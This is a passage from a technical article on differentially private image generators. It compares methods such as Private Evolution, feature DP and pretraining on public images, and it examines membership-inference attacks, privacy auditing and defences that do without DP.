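The variations become the candidates for the next round. An ordinary diffusion model can make a variation by adding some noise to a picture and removing it again.

One private image changes one vote count by 1, however many weights the generator has. For ten rounds with a total privacy budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 12. With 60,000 private images and 600 candidates, the average candidate gets 100 votes, so the popular ones stand out. With 5,000 scans, the average candidate would get only about 8 votes, and the noise would obscure much of the vote.

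The generator limits what the method can achieve. Variation and selection can only find pictures that the generator is able to make. Gong and colleagues used one trained on ImageNet, and their results at two budgets show the effect on accuracy:

| Dataset | Private Evolution, ε = 1 | Private Evolution, ε = 10 | Best method, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| MNIST | 27.9% | 32.7% | 98.1% |
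| EuroSAT | 32.1% | 36.8% | 83.6% |
| Camelyon | 63.3% | 64.9% | 87.0% |

On MNIST, a tenfold increase in the privacy budget raised accuracy by less than five points, so privacy noise can't be the main problem there. The images come from an ImageNet generator, which rarely produces anything like a handwritten digit.

Sim-PE, a later version, can fix this by replacing the neural generator with other software, such as computer graphics tools. It reached 93.6% on MNIST at ε = 10 and 89.1% at ε = 1, according to figures that Tsai and colleagues quote. It still requires software that can draw something close to the private images, which is easier to find for digits than for tumours.

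### Protecting less of each image

Feature differential privacy, or feature DP, changes the guarantee by dividing each record into public and protected features and limiting only what the output reveals about the protected ones. Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues proposed it in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025). In one experiment, they treated a blurred copy of each training image as public and protected only the detail that blurring removes.

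On photographs of animal faces at ε = 8, the FID fell from 286.7 under ordinary DP to 101.9 under feature DP. The model can learn layout and colour from the blurred copies without privacy noise, so it needs the noisy gradients only to learn the detail.

Although the two scores have the same ε, feature DP protects less than ordinary DP. If the blurred copies are public, anyone can see which images were in the training set, which ordinary DP would hide. A blurred scan may still show a large tumour, and a blurred face may still be recognisable to someone who knows the person. The method suits images whose blurred versions are harmless or already published, though even then an FID of 101.9 is poor.

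### When the public images don't match

ImageNet has no satellite photographs taken from directly above, no handwritten digits and no microscope slides. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, pretraining made the generated images look much more like the real ones but hardly more useful for training a classifier. At ε = 10, FID fell from 168.8 for DPDM to 24.2 for PDP-Diffusion, while classifier accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.8%.

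The evidence conflicts on whether pretraining helps with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. *From Easy to Hard* found that pretraining on ImageNet lowered accuracy on the two datasets by 4.4% on average at ε = 1, although it improved the FID. In Gong and colleagues' benchmark at the same budget, pretraining raised accuracy from 89.2% to 94.5% on MNIST and from 76.4% to 79.2% on Fashion-MNIST. The two studies pretrained differently, and the benchmark's baseline without pretraining was weaker on MNIST.

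Longer pretraining on poorly matched images doesn't help. When Gong and colleagues increased PDP-Diffusion's pretraining from 25,000 to 400,000 steps, accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.4% to 97.1%.

Pretraining on even closely matched public images adds little when the private images are simple enough to learn from scratch. For MNIST, Liu and colleagues pretrained on handwritten letters, after checking with a private version of FID that these resembled the digits more closely than other candidates. This gave 95.9% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 95.2% for Dockhorn and colleagues' model without pretraining.

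For faces, the choice of public pretraining images can matter more than the privacy budget. On 32 by 32 CelebA images, Tsai and colleagues got an FID of 12.5 at ε = 1 after pretraining on ImageNet, but 39.3 even at ε = 10 after pretraining on CIFAR-10, which has no class for people.

### Do the remedies add up?

Pretraining and average images both give DP-SGD a better starting point, but using both can lower accuracy. When Gong and colleagues added DP-FETA's average images to eleven other methods on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 10, the average accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.6%. DPDM, which has no pretraining, improved from 85.6% to 87.3%, but PrivImage, which is pretrained, fell from 87.1% to 86.4%. DP-GAN fell from 70.3% to 55.4%.

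FETA-Pro's stages also worked badly with pretraining. On CelebA at ε = 1, adding them to PrivImage worsened the FID from 12.3 to 23.1, while accuracy hardly changed. The researchers advise against the combination. The FID probably worsened because the network trains on the crude images after the public photographs, which overwrites some of the detail it had already learned.

*From Easy to Hard* reports that adding average images to PrivImage on MNIST at ε = 1 improved FID from 10.9 to 8.0 and accuracy from 93.1% to 96.6%. On Camelyon, the same combination raised accuracy from 82.0% to 83.1% but worsened FID from 39.1 to 46.2. Average images seem to help when the public images are a poor match for the private ones, because there is less useful detail to overwrite.

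Choosing public images more carefully combines better with other methods. In Gong and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, using only the matching 5% of ImageNet raised accuracy from 64.8% to 68.3% for DP-LDM and from 54.7% to 67.7% for Private Evolution, but by only one point for DP-LoRA.

### Are the public images really public?

A DP guarantee for the private training stage covers only the private images, so it doesn't protect people whose photographs were in the pretraining data. *From Easy to Hard++* cites a warning by Tramèr and colleagues that public datasets may themselves compromise privacy. For example, GPT-2, a language model trained on public web text, memorised a named man's phone number.

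The same can happen with images. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion can reproduce photographs of recognisable people. A hospital that adapts Stable Diffusion to its scans might therefore publish a model that protects its patients but still leaks photographs of other people. Gong and colleagues avoid pretraining on LAION, a huge collection of web images, because of privacy and copyright concerns. But Liu and colleagues used a model trained on LAION to generate 256 by 256 faces from text descriptions, with an FID of 15.6 at ε = 10.

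Curated collections don't fully avoid the problem. *From Easy to Hard* suggests that ImageNet helps with CelebA because it contains faces. If so, part of the improvement comes from photos of real people whose privacy isn't protected. A trainer could instead use images collected with consent or, as Sim-PE does, pictures made by graphics software.

A trainer can also do without public images, but the resulting loss of quality depends on the data. The next table gives each method's FID and accuracy at ε = 1, except for CIFAR-10, where it gives only accuracy.

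| Method | Public images | MNIST | CelebA | Camelyon | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM | no | 36.1, 89.2% | 153.9, 74.5% | 111.9, 80.6% | 28.9% |
| DP-FETA | no | 13.7, 95.6% | 60.2, 82.3% | 52.8, 77.3% | 35.1% |
| FETA-Pro | no | 8.0, 97.3% | 48.0, 90.0% | 31.0, 84.0% | 37.9% |
| PDP-Diffusion | yes | 8.9, 94.5% | 17.2, 89.4% | 15.0, 85.2% | 59.3% |
| PrivImage | yes | 7.6, 94.0% | 12.3, 90.8% | 15.2, 82.8% | 74.5% |
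| Private Evolution | yes | 48.0, 27.9% | 23.0, 70.5% | 71.5, 63.3% | 64.6% |

On MNIST, FETA-Pro has the highest accuracy of the six methods. On CelebA and Camelyon, its accuracy is within about one point of the best pretrained method's, although its FID is at least twice as high. Pretraining on public images would therefore add little for a hospital that wants to train diagnostic software on scans like Camelyon's. It would help more if radiologists had to view the images, or if the scans were as varied as the photographs in CIFAR-10. On that dataset, FETA-Pro's accuracy is almost 37 points below PrivImage's.

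## How much leakage does the noise remove in practice?

In most tests, attackers can hardly tell which images a privately trained generator learned from, even at ε = 10. Similar generators trained without privacy noise leak much more. Some researchers conclude that far less noise would be enough, or that defences without DP could replace the noise. Others reply that these tests cover only known attacks.

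### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

Researchers usually measure leakage with membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether an image was in the training set. Against a diffusion model, the attacker typically adds noise to the image, has the denoiser remove it, and guesses "yes" if the error is below a threshold. This works because models tend to denoise their training images slightly better than new ones.

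DP limits the share of members an attacker can catch at a given rate of false accusations. Rearranging that limit gives a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((share of members caught − δ) / share of non-members accused)

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues' attack on unprotected CIFAR-10 models correctly identified 71% of members and wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, so ε for that training must be at least ln 71, or about 4.3. Applying the same inequality to the attacker's "no" answers gives a second lower bound, and the larger bound is the one to use.

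If the lower bound exceeds the ε that a trainer claims, the claim is false. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes how auditors test DP software this way, by running it many times on two neighbouring datasets and measuring how well an attacker can tell the results apart. The measured rates vary by chance, so auditors calculate the bound from confidence intervals for both rates, as *UniAud* (2025) explains.

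An attack that fails or gives only a low lower bound on ε doesn't put an upper limit on ε, because the attack may just have been weak. In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), stronger attacks raised the lower bounds on ε for private CIFAR-10 classifiers.

### Attacks on private diffusion models

Do and Alabi (2026) trained diffusion models on 1,000 CelebA faces in *DIME*, one without privacy and three with DP-SGD. They ran five attacks on each model, including a new one of their own. The table shows the share of training images the attacker correctly identifies when it wrongly labels 1% of other images as training images. The third column is calculated with the tight Gaussian formula, which describes DP-SGD well when the noise multiplier is large.

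| ε | Limit from the definition of DP | Limit for Gaussian noise | Best of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 55% | 8% | 1.4% |
| 10 | none | 37% | 1.4% |
| No privacy | none | none | 22.4% |

Random guessing would catch 1% of members. The test used 500 members, so 1.8% is only nine images, and none of the three private results is clearly better than guessing. At ε = 1, even the theoretical limit is close to guessing, so it hardly differs from the observed result, but at ε = 10 the limit is much higher than what was observed.

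These models may have learned little that could leak, because private training on so few images requires very large noise. With the 35 million weights of Do and Alabi's main models, the noise would be at least 490 times as long as the longest possible average gradient at ε = 1, and at least 66 times as long at ε = 10. A model that has learned almost nothing would pass any privacy test, so a more informative test would attack private models that also produce good images.

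*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* reports both leakage and image quality, but only for MNIST. The researchers trained 20 shadow models, which an attacker trains on similar data to learn what scores members usually get, and then attacked a diffusion model and two kinds of GAN. Of the two GANs, the table includes only the better one, which adjusts how often it trains its discriminator. Each attack column gives the share of members correctly identified, then the share of non-members mistaken for members.

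| ε | Diffusion, attack | Diffusion, FID | GAN, attack | GAN, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56%, 40% | 14.1 | 33%, 32% | 18.6 |
| 5 | 49%, 35% | 30.2 | 69%, 68% | 34.1 |
| 1 | 36%, 26% | 72.9 | 8%, 7% | 73.2 |

Without privacy noise, the attack on the diffusion model correctly identified 92% of training-set members and wrongly labeled 35% of non-members as members, which implies an ε of at least 2.1. With the noise, this lower bound fell to about 0.3 at all three privacy budgets. The GAN had almost no measurable leakage, and at ε = 1 its images were about as good as the diffusion model's.

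The attack on the diffusion model did surprisingly well at ε = 1. Using only the model's losses on ordinary digits, it reached a gap of 10 percentage points between the two shares. Gaussian noise at that budget allows a gap of at most about 11 points, even for an attacker who sees every training update and knows all the other images. However, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. The attack results have no error margins, so some of the 10 points may be chance.

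The comparison with GANs is also uneven. The attack on the diffusion model used a particularly strong method, which compares how likely each loss is for a member and for a non-member, while the attack on the GANs used a simpler classifier on the discriminator's raw scores.

The researchers also offer a theoretical explanation. A diffusion model's training loss gives large weights to lightly noised images, which makes the loss more sensitive to small changes in the network. Their upper bound on leakage is therefore higher for diffusion models than for GANs. But a higher upper bound doesn't show that the actual leakage is higher, and neither bound includes the amount of privacy noise.

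### Is a noise level of 0.15 enough?

*No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* tests much smaller amounts of noise. The researchers trained generators on 100 MNIST digits, ten of each kind, with DP-SGD noise levels from 0 to 0.4. For the privacy test, they trained one model on data containing a single image of a zero and another on data containing no zeros. They estimated how densely each model's generated images clustered around that zero, and called the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities the empirical ε.

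The empirical ε fell quickly as the noise increased and was close to zero at a noise level of 0.15. Another test compared how close generated pictures and held-out real pictures came to the training images. On MNIST, the two matched best at 0.15 for all three types of generator tested. The diffusion model's FID rose from 67 without noise to 109 at a noise level of 0.10 and 139 at 0.20, so even this little noise lowered quality a lot on such a small dataset.

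The paper doesn't give the batch size, number of steps or clipping threshold, so the formal ε is uncertain. If 0.15 is the noise multiplier and δ is 10⁻⁵, a single step on the full dataset gives an ε of about 50, and 100 steps give about 2,500. By Ertan and van Dijk's formula, a multiplier of 0.15 could offer meaningful privacy only if each pass through the data were split into about 4.5 billion batches.

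An empirical ε near zero and a formal ε in the thousands can both be correct because they describe different attackers. The empirical ε estimates how much one generated picture reveals about one training image, after a program has reduced the pictures to a few numbers. An attacker with the model's weights, or with thousands of its pictures, has far more information. The formal ε assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update made during training, and a hospital would never publish those updates. The risk from releasing the model probably lies between the two, but nobody can yet calculate it.

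### Defences without a guarantee

If real attackers are so much weaker than the theory assumes, a trainer might do better to block known attacks directly. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists tests in which DP-SGD made diffusion training fail. It also reports that SMP-LoRA, which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion without DP, protects membership privacy while keeping image quality good.

Guo, Han and Wu (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, limit how often the model sees each image at each noise level:

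1. The trainer divides the training images into ten groups.
2. The model trains normally for five passes, while the trainer records how much the loss falls for each group at each diffusion step. A large fall suggests memorisation.
3. At each diffusion step, the trainer excludes three of the ten groups for the rest of training, choosing mainly those whose loss fell most.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who can see the model's weights and gradients. In the last column, the attacker is again allowed to wrongly label 1% of non-members as members.

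| Defence | FID | Members caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 23.9% |
| DP-SGD | 22.1 | 9.1% |
| Weight decay | 27.2 | 1.4% |
| Training on another model's filtered output | 55.2 | 1.3% |
| Adaptive Diffusion Freezing | 17.7 | 3.4% |

Freezing gave the best images and leaked less than DP-SGD. It took 2.4 times as long as ordinary training, nearly as long as DP-SGD. Guo and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew which groups the trainer had excluded at each step. This attacker did better than the standard attacker, but worse than the standard attacker did against an unprotected model.

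However, the DP-SGD in this comparison probably used very little noise. Guo and colleagues don't state its ε, but they report an FID of 22.1. That is far better than the 69.0 that FETA-Pro, a recent private method that uses no public images, reached at ε = 10. The experiment therefore probably compares two defences that both lack a useful privacy guarantee.

The freezing method may also miss the images most at risk. Each group contains 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, so one unusual image hardly affects the group's average loss. That image is still used for training at most of the diffusion steps, with no limit on its gradient. Even for single images, a falling loss correlated only weakly (0.23) with the attack's success.

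### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

An attack's average success can hide the complete exposure of one person. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) give the example of a program that publishes whether one person is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, but the attack's average success across a dataset of 50,000 people is almost no better than guessing.

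They found a milder version of this in real classifiers. Using 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, they measured how often an attacker could tell that each image was in the training data, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the images that weren't. The average rate over all images, which is the standard measure, was 4%, but the rate for the most exposed image was 99.9%. The most exposed images had wrong labels or unusual content, such as a boat on land. In a hospital's data, they might be the scans of patients with rare conditions.

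Aerni and colleagues tested five defences that don't use DP. They planted images designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones and adapted the attack to each defence. The attacks revealed about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluations. DP-SGD with little noise protected the planted images better than all five defences at similar accuracy, although its ε was too large to give a meaningful formal guarantee. This supports using a little noise when strong privacy would ruin the images, but not replacing the noise with a defence that has only passed tests of average leakage. Nobody appears to have run this kind of test on Adaptive Diffusion Freezing.

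Attacks are also improving. On an unprotected CIFAR-10 diffusion model, Do and Alabi's new attack identified 50.8% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of other images, compared with 16.1% for the strongest earlier attack with a similar number of queries. Earlier attacks mostly measured how well the model reconstructs an image. The new one also estimates how many similar training images surround that image, which helps it avoid mistaking a typical new image for a training image.

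A new attack can also get past a defence that mostly stopped an older one. In *Noise as a Probe*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 2,500 captioned photographs, with and without a defence that monitors memorisation during training. The defence cut the share of members caught by an older attack, SecMI, from 17.0% to 2.1%, again at 1% false accusations. It cut the share caught by their own attack only from 22.9% to 18.0%.

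The defence seems almost completely successful when tested only with SecMI, which needs access to the denoiser's intermediate steps. The new attack needs only the finished pictures and control over the starting noise. The attacker runs the public version of Stable Diffusion backwards to turn a photograph into starting noise that still carries traces of it. The fine-tuned model then generates a picture from that noise. If the picture closely resembles the photograph, the photograph was probably in the training set.

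### What the guarantee leaves out

A DP guarantee also holds against future attacks, but it usually protects only single images, as Gong notes. With Gaussian noise, having ten scans of one patient can multiply μ, the ratio of sensitivity to noise, by ten, so an ε of 1 per scan becomes about 14 for the patient at δ = 10⁻⁵. A trainer can protect patients directly by clipping each patient's combined gradient. But if each patient has ten scans, there are only a tenth as many patients as scans, so the noise has to be ten times as large.

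Attack results rarely cover this risk either. Do and Alabi kept each person's photographs either all inside or all outside the training set, because DP-SGD's guarantee for single images doesn't address what different photographs of one person have in common. Their test therefore doesn't show whether an attacker with a new photograph of someone could tell that the model was trained on other photographs of that person.

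Most published privacy budgets also leave out the search for good settings. Suppose a hospital trains 25 models at ε = 1 with different learning rates and publishes the one whose images look most like its scans. The choice depends on all 25 models, so under ordinary composition their combined μ is five times that of one model, which gives a total ε of about 6. Keeping the total at 1 would require five times as much noise in every run, and comparing the images with the private scans would also need noise. Methods that account only for the selected model can give a smaller total ε, and tuning on similar public images adds nothing to it.

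The guarantee at ε = 10 is weak for typical images. An attacker could still identify up to 37% of members with a 1% false-positive rate, which is more than any of the five attacks achieved on Do and Alabi's unprotected faces. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure the low leakage they observed at ε = 10. It is more useful for the most exposed images. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, an attacker could identify the most exposed image in Aerni and colleagues' unprotected classifiers 99.9% of the time, while Gaussian noise at ε = 10 would limit this to about 14% for any image.
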